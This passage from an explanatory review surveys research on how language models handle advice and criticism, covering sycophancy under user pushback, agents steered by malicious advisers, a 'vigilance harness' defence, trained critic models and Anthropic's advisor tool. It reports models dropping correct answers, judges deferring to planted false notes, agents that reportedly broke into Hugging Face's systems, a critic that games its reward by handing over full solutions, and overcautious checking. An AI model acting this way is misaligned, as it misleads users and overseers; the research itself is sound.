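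The two biases have opposite effects on confidence, and they almost cancelled out in the Gemma models. After a disagreement, Gemma 3 12B's final confidence averaged 30 points below the ideal when its first answer was hidden and 9 points above when the model could see its first answer. For the larger Gemma, the averages were 34 points below and 1 point above. GPT-4o's confidence was still 25 points too low when it could see its answer. Hiding a model's first answer to make it more open to criticism may therefore lead it to give criticism too much weight.

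A small DeepSeek model could not use the advice at all. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

One reason for overreaction may be that models give too little weight to what they already believe. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured this weight on a scale where a Bayesian receiver scores 1. On arithmetic questions, all nine models scored between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a model treats its own 70% confidence as only about 58%. Disagreement from an 80%-accurate adviser would then lower its confidence to 26% instead of 37%, and agreement would raise it to 85% instead of 90%. The model would therefore overreact to disagreement and underreact to agreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kumaran and colleagues' models also overreacted slightly to agreement.

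Kawada and Kellis also found that, on some logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer to be invalid still adopted it 93–100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. This is a more serious problem for the view that a receiver should be free to refuse advice, because a receiver may accept a false alarm even when it can recognize one.

### Challenges without evidence

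The adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' study came with a stated accuracy, but models also abandon correct answers when a user merely expresses doubt. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user rather than stick to the truth.

In early tests, models often abandoned their answers when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which simply asking models whether they were sure changed 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. SycEval, a 2025 study summarized in *PARROT* (2025), found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of those changes were from wrong to right. Other tests found little benefit. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up about 42% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only 13% of their wrong ones.

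Newer models vary widely in how much a user's disagreement changes their verdicts. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including several released in 2026. Each model judged whether an action in a short story was wrong, then received a one-line reply from a user. The study repeated each exchange without that line for comparison. The replies had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5's verdicts. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdicts 25.5 percentage points more often than in the comparison exchanges when the user fairly confidently gave the opposite opinion, but only 4.0 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 2.9 points for the opinion and 15.2 for the dispute. Across ten of the models, susceptibility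 to one kind of reply was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other.

These stories have no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake. Huang and Zhang therefore also tested models on arithmetic problems. When challenged, Sonnet 4.6 often worked through the problem again, and it dropped wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, mostly changed its answers without showing any new work. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

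Most of these models ran with extended reasoning switched off or at a minimum, which may have affected their results. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the maximum length of their replies in tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on multiple-choice questions.

| Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
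|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With enough room to reason, Qwen3-4B found many of its own mistakes after a challenge that gave no information about them. Studies that cut replies short may therefore make challenges look more harmful than they are. But reasoning did not keep the model from abandoning right answers, and a model that starts with more right answers can lose more of them. In Lee's long-reply tests, only one model's accuracy fell, by a statistically uncertain 1.2 points. That model had started at 76.6%, compared with 66.0% for Qwen3-4B here.

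It is hard to stop a model from abandoning right answers without also making it correct fewer wrong ones. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers, but this also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. He tested the model without letting it reason before answering, so the trade-off may be less severe with full replies.

### Changing uptake without changing the critique

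These experiments suggest ways to make a receiver follow a critic more often without improving the critic. Hiding the receiver's first answer from it raised uptake by 35 to 46 points in three of Kumaran and colleagues' four models. This is practical for a one-letter answer but not for a long program, which the receiver has to see to repair. Telling the receiver that another model wrote the program might have a similar effect, but the researchers tried this only on short answers.

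Models also accept advice more often when they are told the adviser is more accurate, whether or not the stated figure is true. A true figure should help the model receiving the advice, but the developer would have to measure the adviser's accuracy on similar tasks. Gemma's response to the 50% adviser also shows that a low figure does not prevent overreaction.

Describing an adviser as a specialist can make a model more likely to change its answer. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, had models answer yes-or-no questions from medical, scientific and legal texts, then told them that another assistant disagreed. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when the assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when the prompt described it as a specialist. When the anonymous and specialist assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, the specialist label still raised the rate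 of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three older commercial models and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

Changing answers more often did not reliably make a model more or less accurate. In the main test, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers slightly less often when the disagreement was labeled as coming from a specialist than when it was anonymous, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher. But disagreement from a specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models in that test, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Of the four newer models, which Tang and Lin tested on fewer questions, all but Opus 4.8 lost accuracy.

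Those losses probably overstate the danger from a real critic, because the assistant disagreed with every answer, right or wrong. Under Reitich's condition, a model that starts at 90% accuracy gains from such a critic only if it changes wrong answers more than nine times as readily as right ones. Most of the commercial models had ratios of only 1.1 to 2.9. But the critic in the earlier worked example flags wrong answers six times as often as right ones, which cuts the required ratio from 9 to 1.5. If the models kept the same ratios with that critic, some of those that lost accuracy in Tang and Lin's test would gain accuracy instead.

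## Agents advised by honest and by malicious advisers

The advisers in the previous experiments were fictional and had no aims. A real adviser might work against the receiver, because an attacker controls it or because it has a goal of its own. Without a veto it can only talk, which seems to limit the harm. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage an adviser can do by talk alone. It opens with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, urging one another on, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

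At every step, an agent saw the state of its task and one or two sentences of advice, then chose an action. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the advice and had no other influence on the task. Its instructions told it either to help the agent or to steer it wrong, and they usually included the right solution. (For malicious advice on purchases, they named a bad deal to promote instead.) The agent learned only that the advice was what "another player" thought it should do. The researchers used three tasks:

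- *Web navigation.* The agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game. Some pages carry viruses, and the agent fails if it reaches one or uses more than four times as many moves as the shortest route needs. There are four tasks, built from the text of real sites.
- *Online purchases.* The agent picks the best of four listings for an item, at least one of which is a scam. The ten tasks use real listings from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji.
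- *Code merging.* The agent picks one of four pull requests. Only one repairs a security flaw, and the agent cannot run the code to check. There are ten tasks.

The table shows the share of tasks that the agents solved, first by task and then by model.

| | No adviser | Honest adviser | Malicious adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 83.3% | 29.2% |
| Online purchases | 67.8% | 91.7% | 21.7% |
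| Code merging | 66.7% | 98.3% | 40.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 83.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 88.3% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 100% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 100% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 30.0% |
| All | 71.2% | 91.1% | 30.6% |

Honest advice raised success by 19.9 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. With a malicious adviser, the agents chose the best of the four listings less often than they would have by picking at random.

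Opus 4.8 had the most uneven results. Honest advice raised its success by only 3.3 points on average, and in online purchases it did slightly worse with honest advice (60%) than with none (70%). Malicious advice cut its success from 75% to zero in web navigation but only from 70% to 60% in code merging. These were the largest and smallest falls in the study, so a model's resistance on one task is a poor guide to its resistance on another. Across the 18 pairs of model and task, success without an adviser was only weakly related to success with a malicious one (a correlation of 0.28, which could easily be chance).

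There were only four web tasks, so each counts for 25 points and the figures for single models on those tasks are rough. The overall fall is much too large to be noise, and there was also a 20-point fall in a supplementary test with ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. But all the advice came from one model, and a different adviser could be more or less persuasive, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

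Based on these averages, an adviser improves the agent's expected success rate only if it is honest in more than about 67% of tasks. If it is honest in a share *q* of tasks and malicious in the rest, the expected success rate is 91.1*q* + 30.6(1 − *q*) percent, compared with 71.2% without an adviser. This calculation overstates the adviser's value, because it assumes that an honest adviser always knows the answer. An ordinary critic also gives bad advice by mistake, though presumably less persuasively than one that is trying to mislead.

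### Whether the models could tell good advice from bad

An agent might follow bad advice because it can't tell that the advice is bad, or because it can tell but doesn't act on that judgment. To distinguish between these explanations, Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step).

Every model rated good advice significantly higher than bad advice. Good advice averaged 0.54 and bad advice −0.47. The gap was widest in code merging, where good advice averaged 0.92 and bad advice −0.32. In web navigation, good advice averaged only 0.05, perhaps because every site in the task looked dangerous. Opus 4.8 rated bad advice just −0.17 on average, so it was less sure than the other models that the advice was harmful.

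The researchers conclude that the agents had sound judgment but trusted their advisers naively. They suggest that this trust may come from training on human approval, which rewards models for going along with what people say.

Two other studies fit this account. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge whether another agent has completed its task. These judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and disagreed with the verdict the judge had given without the note. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, then failed the work anyway. A second model compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original run.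 It classified 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases like this one, where the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they had investigated for longer.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found a similar gap with invented statistics. When asked to review a single claim about customer retention, Claude Opus 4.5 always noticed that the claim's margin of error was impossibly narrow. When the same claim appeared in a discussion among four sources, the model questioned the figure in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and in about two-thirds of those it still endorsed the source.

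But "naive trust" only partly describes Robinson and colleagues' agents. An agent that trusted its adviser completely would score 100% with honest advice and zero with malicious advice. Opus 4.8 scored 75% and 30%, so it rejected some good advice and accepted much bad advice. The instructions may also have discouraged the agents from using their judgment by requiring them to reply with only a number or letter, whereas the request for a rating made them consider whether the action was any good. A model may therefore fail to evaluate advice because nobody has asked it to. In Lee's experiments, longer replies helped a model find its own mistakes, which makes that plausible.

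Some of the malicious advice also contained good arguments. In one code-merging task, a website sends users to another page after they log in, and the agent must choose a patch that stops attackers from redirecting them to an outside site. The supposedly correct patch rejects any address that names an outside host. The malicious adviser objected that addresses with backslashes could get past it. Browsers do treat a backslash in a web address as a forward slash, and attackers have used this trick against similar checks. An agent persuaded by that objection would count as having failed, even though the weakness is real. We can't tell from one printed example how often this happened, but the adviser had an incentive to use true criticisms when they helped.

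The prompt gave the agents no reason to expect malice either. Some models handle trust very well when they know how reliable a partner is. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model decides over three stages whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. The prompts stated the rules governing the partner's performance and the cost of each option, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, and many of their mistakes were too cautious. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to test in 29 of 32 scenarios where testing was not worth its cost.

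So models do not trust other parties too much in every setting. The results are also consistent with earlier work by Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025). According to Robinson and colleagues, that work found that models could account for an adviser's motives in controlled tests but did so less well with realistic material such as online advertising. A developer who knows how reliable an adviser is should probably tell the agent, though this is harder when the adviser has secretly changed sides.

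### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues' remedy keeps the adviser's words away from the model that chooses the action. They call it a vigilance harness, a harness being the program that runs a model and decides what it sees. At each step:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. A second query, which does not see the advice, rates that action. The rating *v* runs from −1 to 1.
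3. A third query, which sees neither the advice nor the rating, chooses an action of its own.
4. A formula updates *λ*, the estimated chance that the adviser is honest, which starts at 0.5.
5. If the two actions differ, the harness takes the adviser's when *λ* is greater than *τ*, a fixed estimate of how often the agent succeeds on its own. Otherwise it takes the agent's.

The update treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood of seeing this advice from an honest adviser and (1 − *v*)/2 as its likelihood from a malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives

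*λ*′ = (1 + *v*)*λ* / [(1 + *v*)*λ* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *λ*)]

The harness moves only part of the way towards this value:

new *λ* = *λ* + 0.5 × |*v*| × (*λ*′ − *λ*)

The factor |*v*| gives weaker ratings less influence. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on its own, so *τ* is 0.7, and it rates the adviser's first suggestion at 0.8. Then *λ*′ is 0.9 and the new *λ* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.66. This is below 0.7, so the harness ignores the suggestion even though the model considers it very good. The harness would follow it only if the rating exceeded about 0.89. Even a perfect rating only raises *λ* to 0.75, so an agent with a success rate above 75% never follows a first suggestion that differs from its own choice.

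Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simpler remedy. They warned the agent in its instructions that the advice might be helpful or manipulative, and told it to follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct.

| Arrangement | Honest adviser | Malicious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 91.1% | 30.6% |
| Warning | 75.5% | 48.7% |
| Harness, *τ* = the agent's own success rate | 73.9% | 66.9% |
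| Harness, *τ* = 0.5 | 75.6% | 53.1% |
| Harness, *τ* = 0.2 | 73.6% | 1.4% |

With *τ* set to the agent's own success rate, the harness undid most of the damage from malicious advice. It also removed most of the benefit of honest advice, leaving less than 3 of the original 20 points. GPT-5.6 Terra did worse with the harness and an honest adviser (60.0%) than with no adviser (68.9%). The researchers describe the harness as largely retaining the benefits of good advice, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

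Disconnecting the adviser would give 71.2% whether it was honest or malicious. By the same arithmetic, the harness beats that only if the adviser is honest more than about 61% of the time, and having no remedy beats the harness once the adviser is honest more than about 68% of the time. Between those figures the harness is the best of the three, but by less than half a point, and the warning is never the best choice.

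The low setting of *τ*, 0.2, failed because one bad rating cannot bring *λ* below it. From a starting value of 0.5, even the worst possible rating lowers *λ* only to 0.25, so the harness follows the first suggestion regardless of its rating. In online purchases and code merging, where each task is a single decision, the success rate was exactly 100% with honest advice and zero with malicious advice. This suggests that *λ* resets with each task, since otherwise the harness would have stopped following the malicious adviser after a few tasks.

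If so, for single decisions the middle setting amounts to following the adviser whenever the model rates its suggestion above zero. Averaged over purchases and code merging, agents using this rule scored 96.7% with honest advice and 56.7% with malicious advice, compared with 95.0% and 31.3% with no remedy. Without an adviser, the agents scored 67.3% on these tasks, so under this rule an adviser would raise their average score if it were honest in more than about 27% of tasks.

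This is better evidence for the researchers' view of the models' judgment than the average ratings are. With malicious advice, the unprotected agents lost more than half of their successes on these two tasks. When the decision rested on the models' own ratings, they lost about a sixth. Adopting the setting on this basis would be risky, though, because it looks best only in hindsight and on just 20 tasks. In web navigation, it solved only 33.3% of tasks with an honest adviser, compared with 79.2% without one. This is probably partly because the models gave good links low ratings. The agent may also have used up moves it needed by switching between the adviser's route and its own.

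A better harness might replace *τ* with the agent's confidence in the particular decision, as in the Bayesian rule for switching answers. An agent that solves 70% of tasks may be almost certain about one and guessing at another, and a single success rate doesn't distinguish between them. The developer also needs tasks with known answers to estimate *τ*. The harness needs three queries per step, and these used more text than the warning did.

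### Warnings, placement and fixed rules

Against malicious advice, the warning raised success by 28.3 points in online purchases and 25.0 in web navigation, but only 0.8 in code merging. With only a general warning, agents have no help identifying which advice to distrust, and their success fell by 15.6 points when the adviser was honest.

Other instructions meant to help models resist bad advice can also make them reject good advice. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users challenge three models' right and wrong answers, and told the models to change an answer only for reasons that survived a re-check. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to wrong users who claimed authority 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted corrections from users who were right only 38% of the time, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also gave in less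 to both kinds of user and became no better at telling them apart. Brown and colleagues likewise found that simple countermeasures blocked helpful corrections along with harmful ones.

More specific instructions may work better. Pradhan and Goley told models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. Influence is measured on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matches the other sources and 1 means it matches the source in question. On this scale, the instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 by 0.24 and that of valid statistics by 0.05. Pradhan and Goley describe the overall result as blanket scepticism, which is accurate for some models, but Opus 4.5 did distinguish to some extent between impossible and valid statistics.

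Developers can also limit an adviser's influence by choosing where its comments appear and how the prompt describes their source. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the false note had the most effect in the system prompt, where a developer gives standing instructions, or in a final message from the user. It had about half as much effect in the middle of the record of the agent's work. A claim attributed to an expert influenced the judge more than one attributed to another AI judge, and asking the judge to check for a fault had much less effect than asserting that it existed. An advisory critic that asks questions may therefore do less damage if someone corrupts it, but it may also be easier to ignore when it is right.

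For some actions, a fixed rule can prevent an adviser from influencing the decision. Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never made the change without valid verification, even though users claimed authority, cited sources and repeated their demands. The five included Llama 3.3 70B, which had almost always given up its right answers under pressure. The rule works because the agent can check the condition without relying on the person pressuring it. Robinson and colleagues' agents had no similar way to check which listing was a scam.

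## Critics built to advise agents during a task

In Robinson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 could usually see the solution when it wrote honest advice. A critic in practical use has to decide for itself what would help, and it can easily get this wrong, because a true comment may still lead an agent to check something that doesn't matter. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Caddie almost entirely on whether the agent succeeded after reading its advice.

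### Training on the agent's success

The agent in training is Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its weights stay frozen, so it learns nothing from the process. The critic starts as a copy of the same model, and only the critic changes. One round of training works like this:

1. The agent starts a task, and the program pauses it at a random step within the first ten.
2. The critic reads the task and everything the agent has done so far, then writes 16 alternative critiques. Each has a short analysis and some advice.
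3. The program adds each critique to its own copy of the paused task, and the agent continues to the end.
4. Each critique earns a reward equal to the share of its continuations that succeed.
5. Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In symbols, suppose the agent continues *N* times after critique *i*, and *R*(*τ*ᵢₙ) is 1 if continuation *n* succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reward is

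*R*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σₙ *R*(*τ*ᵢₙ)

and the update weights each critique by (*R*ᵢ − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. In the main experiments *N* is 1, so every reward is 0 or 1. If four of the 16 critiques lead to success, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.43. The four successful critiques get a weight of about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. If all 16 lead to the same result, nothing distinguishes them, and the program discards the group.

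This method doesn't require anyone to label an agent's individual steps as right or wrong. Those labels are hard to assign because a step that achieved nothing may have been necessary exploration.

The reward measures each critique against other critiques, not against giving no critique. Suppose an agent would succeed 60% of the time without a critique, 40% with one critique and 50% with another. Training favours the second critique, although the agent would do better with neither. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting the agent's unaided success rate from the reward. On 20 validation tasks, that version improved faster at first but later fell behind. The test was too small to rank the two, and they kept the simpler reward.

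After training, the agent can choose at any step to call the critic instead of acting. It can do this up to three times per task, and a call doesn't use up an action. The agent cannot ask a specific question. The critic reads the history and returns general feedback, which the agent is free to ignore. The agent's instructions recommend at least one call, so it doesn't decide entirely on its own when to ask.

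### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Polezhaev and colleagues trained separate critics for different tasks, including MuSiQue and ALFWorld. MuSiQue asks questions that require linking two to four facts, such as where a film's director was born. In one version the agent searches 20 supplied passages, and in the other it searches Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores.

Caddie raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9% with supplied passages and from 23.8% to 49.7% on ALFWorld. With an untrained critic, the same small model given only instructions, success was 23.3% and 20.2% respectively, so training accounts for nearly all of both gains. With Wikipedia, success was 10.4% without a critic, 16.1% with the untrained critic and 21.1% with Caddie, so training accounts for only about half of that gain.

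The critic for supplied passages also helped three larger agents that were not used in its training. The table shows their success rates, with standard errors of 2 to 3 percentage points. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
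| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

The smallest agent with Caddie did better than Kimi K3 alone, but this is limited evidence of Kimi K3's ability because the test had unusual constraints. It required at least three searches, left room for only about 8,000 tokens of text, and accepted only answers that matched a reference almost word for word. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B directly on the task, it reached 49.7% without a critic. A small model can therefore overtake a large one by learning how this test works, and some of Caddie's advice may convey the same knowledge.

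With Wikipedia, the larger agents gained less. Kimi K3 improved by 6.2 points, while the other two each improved by 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

Polezhaev and colleagues also tried both MuSiQue critics, without further training, on web research questions (DeepDive) and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline (*τ*³). Knowledge of the test can't explain gains on these other kinds of task. The critic trained with Wikipedia raised average success in all six combinations of two agents and three tasks, by 1.0 to 7.8 points. The critic trained with supplied passages raised it in five and lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success on DeepDive by 4.3 points.

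These tests are small, with 64 research questions, 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks. The researchers ran every task eight times, but their error estimates cover only the variation between runs, and not how much the results would change with different tasks. On the airline tasks, Qwen3.8-27B gained 3.7 points, which is less than the 5 points a single task is worth.

### Harm from untrained critics

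Kimi K3 did worst when another copy of Kimi K3 advised it. Its success rate fell from 38.6% to 30.2%, so the advice must have turned more than a fifth of its would-be successes into failures. The small untrained critic lowered Kimi K3's success rate by less.

An untrained critic's effect also varied by task. The Kimi K3 critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's success on shop tasks from 50.3% to 59.7%, the highest rate with any critic on those tasks, but lowered it on airline tasks from 74.4% to 62.5%. Agent-RRM, an earlier critic trained on explanations and scores written by a teacher model, lowered it to 49.4%.

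The most likely reason is that untrained critics kept recommending more work. On MuSiQue, they were told to advise what information to look for next, which suits an agent that gives up too early but not one that already has the answer. The researchers' analysis of DeepDive runs fits this explanation. Qwen3-4B, which tended to stop before it had enough evidence, gained most from advice about what to search for, while Qwen3.8-27B, which tended to keep searching, gained most from being told to answer. Since the agents chose when to ask for advice, these comparisons can't establish cause.

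In one published example, the agent had already found the title of the engineering paper it was looking for. The untrained critic then told it to verify that a textbook's co-author had worked at Stanford and to check where the paper's other authors worked. None of the critic's suggestions was false, but the agent spent its remaining budget following them and never submitted the title.

### Advice on request and on a schedule

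The same critic can help or harm depending on when its advice arrives. Polezhaev and colleagues gave two agents a single critique at a fixed step of the MuSiQue task with supplied passages. The table shows the agents' success rates.

| Agent | No critic | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 22.1% | 17.8% | 30.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 36.4% | 35.4% | 41.5% | 36.4% |

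For Qwen3-4B, moving the critique from step 3 to step 4 turned an apparent loss into a gain of 9 points. The researchers could explain only some of these timing effects. In the airline tasks, for example, advice at step 2 could keep an agent from pursuing the wrong booking record, but by step 3 the agent had already committed to it.

Letting the agent decide when to ask for advice removes the need to search for the best step at which to give it, but the agent doesn't necessarily choose well. When Polezhaev and colleagues limited the agent to one request, giving advice at a well-chosen fixed step sometimes worked better. On Wikipedia questions, Qwen3.8-27B solved 25.9% with advice at step 4 and 19.1% with advice on request. The researchers selected these comparisons to show cases where fixed timing did better, so they don't indicate how often that happens. Even 25.9% is no better than the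 26.7% that the model scored without a critic in the main test.

Critics trained at steps where the agent chose to ask for advice did about as well on the original task as critics trained at random steps, but they transferred less consistently to other agents and tasks. This is probably because different agents get stuck in different places, and training at random steps covers more of them.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project from the University of California, Berkeley, gave advice at scheduled points, either before the response, after a complete attempt or, for coding agents, every five steps. According to Polezhaev and colleagues, it, like Caddie, trained a small model to advise a frozen one and rewarded the adviser only for the other model's success. Advisers trained with a cheap model also worked with leading ones. Caddie mainly adds a comparison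 of critiques from the same point in an unfinished task, so that the critic learns to rescue an attempt already under way.

### Critics that supply the answer

A critic rewarded for the agent's success doesn't have to give advice in any ordinary sense. If a task needs no further outside information, the critic can solve it and tell the agent to copy the solution. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this in mathematics, where the critic increasingly wrote out solutions after a few hundred training steps.

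The reward makes giving the agent a full solution the critic's best strategy. An agent given only a general hint still has to do the rest of the work and may fail, while an agent that reliably copies a complete and correct solution will succeed every time, so no hint can earn more. The critic is then solving the task itself, and success rates no longer show whether it can give guidance that another agent could use.

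The researchers describe this mainly as a problem for self-contained tasks. It is less likely in tasks that require searching, because the critic cannot search. But once the evidence is in the transcript, the critic can find the answer there. In the engineering paper example, Caddie told the agent to return the final answer and quoted the title in full, although its general instructions forbade it to complete the task. The agent had found the title itself, so Caddie added only the decision to stop. This was useful, but Caddie came closer to making that decision than to commenting on it.

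Caddie's advice was sometimes wrong in its details. In one shop task, it told the agent to call a function, "update_order", that would change a delivery address and a watch in one step. This function does not seem to exist. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does not include it among the order-changing functions it lists for the previous version of the test. The agent instead changed the address and then the watch, and both changes succeeded. A program that followed Caddie's instruction literally would probably have failed, so the agent's freedom to adapt the advice seems to have helped here.

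### Anthropic's advisor tool

Caddie is a small critic that can help larger agents. Anthropic's advisor tool instead requires the adviser to be at least as capable as the executor that does the task.

The executor cannot attach a question when it asks for advice. According to Anthropic, the adviser reads a transcript that includes the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. The adviser has no tools of its own, so it cannot open a file or run a test to check its advice. The executor does not see the adviser's reasoning. It receives only the advice, which may be a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

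When the newest Opus model is the adviser, the executor receives its advice, but the developer gets only an encrypted version. Claude Opus 4.8 gives developers its advice as readable text. A developer using the newer model can still compare results with and without an adviser, but cannot check which advice was valid or whether the executor rejected the bad parts.

Anthropic's suggested instructions for coding tasks tell the executor to give the advice "serious weight". The executor should depart from it if a recommended step fails when tried, or if a primary source such as a file contradicts a specific claim. A pass on the executor's own test isn't a sufficient reason, because the test may not cover the problem the advice was meant to address. If the executor already has evidence that conflicts with the advice, it should not silently change course but should describe the conflict to the adviser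 and ask once more which consideration should decide.

This is a sensible answer to the problem in Brown and colleagues' study, where judges reached the right verdict and then deferred to a false note. It makes the executor state its evidence before giving way. But it sends the dispute back to the adviser, which can only reread a transcript it may already have misjudged. Anthropic describes similar behaviour in Claude Code, its programming agent, where Claude generally follows the advice but reports a conflict when its own evidence contradicts a claim. Neither page gives figures for how often executors reject advice, or how often they are right to do so.

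Anthropic has measured the effect of requiring the executor to consult an adviser before acting. One set of instructions required a consultation before the first change to any file but did not require the executor to follow the advice. Similar instructions raised Haiku's pass rate on an internal coding test by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a 1,266-question web-browsing test by about 4 points. A similar rule for Opus added 7 to 10 points on tasks where Opus had asked for advice too rarely, but it also led to needless consultations elsewhere, and the net effect on mixed work was roughly zero. Haiku's instructions changed in several ways at once, so the required consultation may not be the only cause of its results.

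#### Benchmark and cost figures

When it launched the tool, Anthropic reported that an Opus 4.6 adviser raised Sonnet 4.6's score on a multilingual programming test by 2.7 points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. An adviser can save money if its plan spares the executor enough wasted work. But in the run without the adviser, Sonnet used adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how much to reason before it answers. In the run with the adviser, Sonnet had thinking turned off and received Anthropic's suggested instructions. Turning off thinking usually saves money too, so the figures don't show how much the advice saved.

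The comparison for Haiku 4.5 is cleaner because thinking was off in both runs and Haiku did not receive the suggested coding instructions. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus adviser. Anthropic says the pair cost 85% less than Sonnet alone but scored 29% lower, which implies that Sonnet scored about 58%. A developer who cares mostly about accuracy would therefore do better to use Sonnet.

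Anthropic's *Claude models explained* later reported that on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's own score at 63% of the price. It doesn't give Sonnet 5's score without the adviser, so the comparison is evidence of value for money but doesn't show how much the advice helped. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells both models.

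### Critiques used as training material

Critiques can also influence an agent that receives no advice during a task. Zeng and colleagues recorded critiques of an agent's past attempts and trained the agent on them. They used four agents from the Nemotron 3 and Gemma 4 families of open models, with customer service tasks from an earlier version of the *τ*³ test and tasks from WebShop, an online shopping test.

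The agent first attempted each training task 16 times. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed the attempts step by step, with access to information the agent lacked, such as the correct actions or the product to buy. When it found a mistake, it wrote one sentence in the agent's voice explaining what was wrong, followed by the correct action. Each training example included the mistake and a message that a coach had flagged it, and trained the agent to produce the explanation and the correct action. During the final tests, the agent had no coach to flag its mistakes.

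The table compares this method with simpler versions. The first column of figures averages the published results across all eight combinations of agent and task. The second leaves out Nemotron on WebShop, where the differences were unusually large.

| Training target after a mistake | Average success | Without Nemotron on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8% | 45.4% |
| Correct action, mistake removed from view | 51.2% | 54.0% |
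| Correct action, mistake kept in view | 52.5% | 54.7% |
| Critique only | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Critique and correct action | 59.5% | 59.6% |

Critiques alone did better than corrections alone in all eight combinations, by an average of 5.0 points, or 3.1 without the unusual case. Zeng and colleagues conclude that explaining a mistake teaches more than showing the right action. But the two are hard to separate completely, because a good explanation often implies the correction. One sample critique in their instructions reads "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", which leaves little doubt about what the agent should have done.

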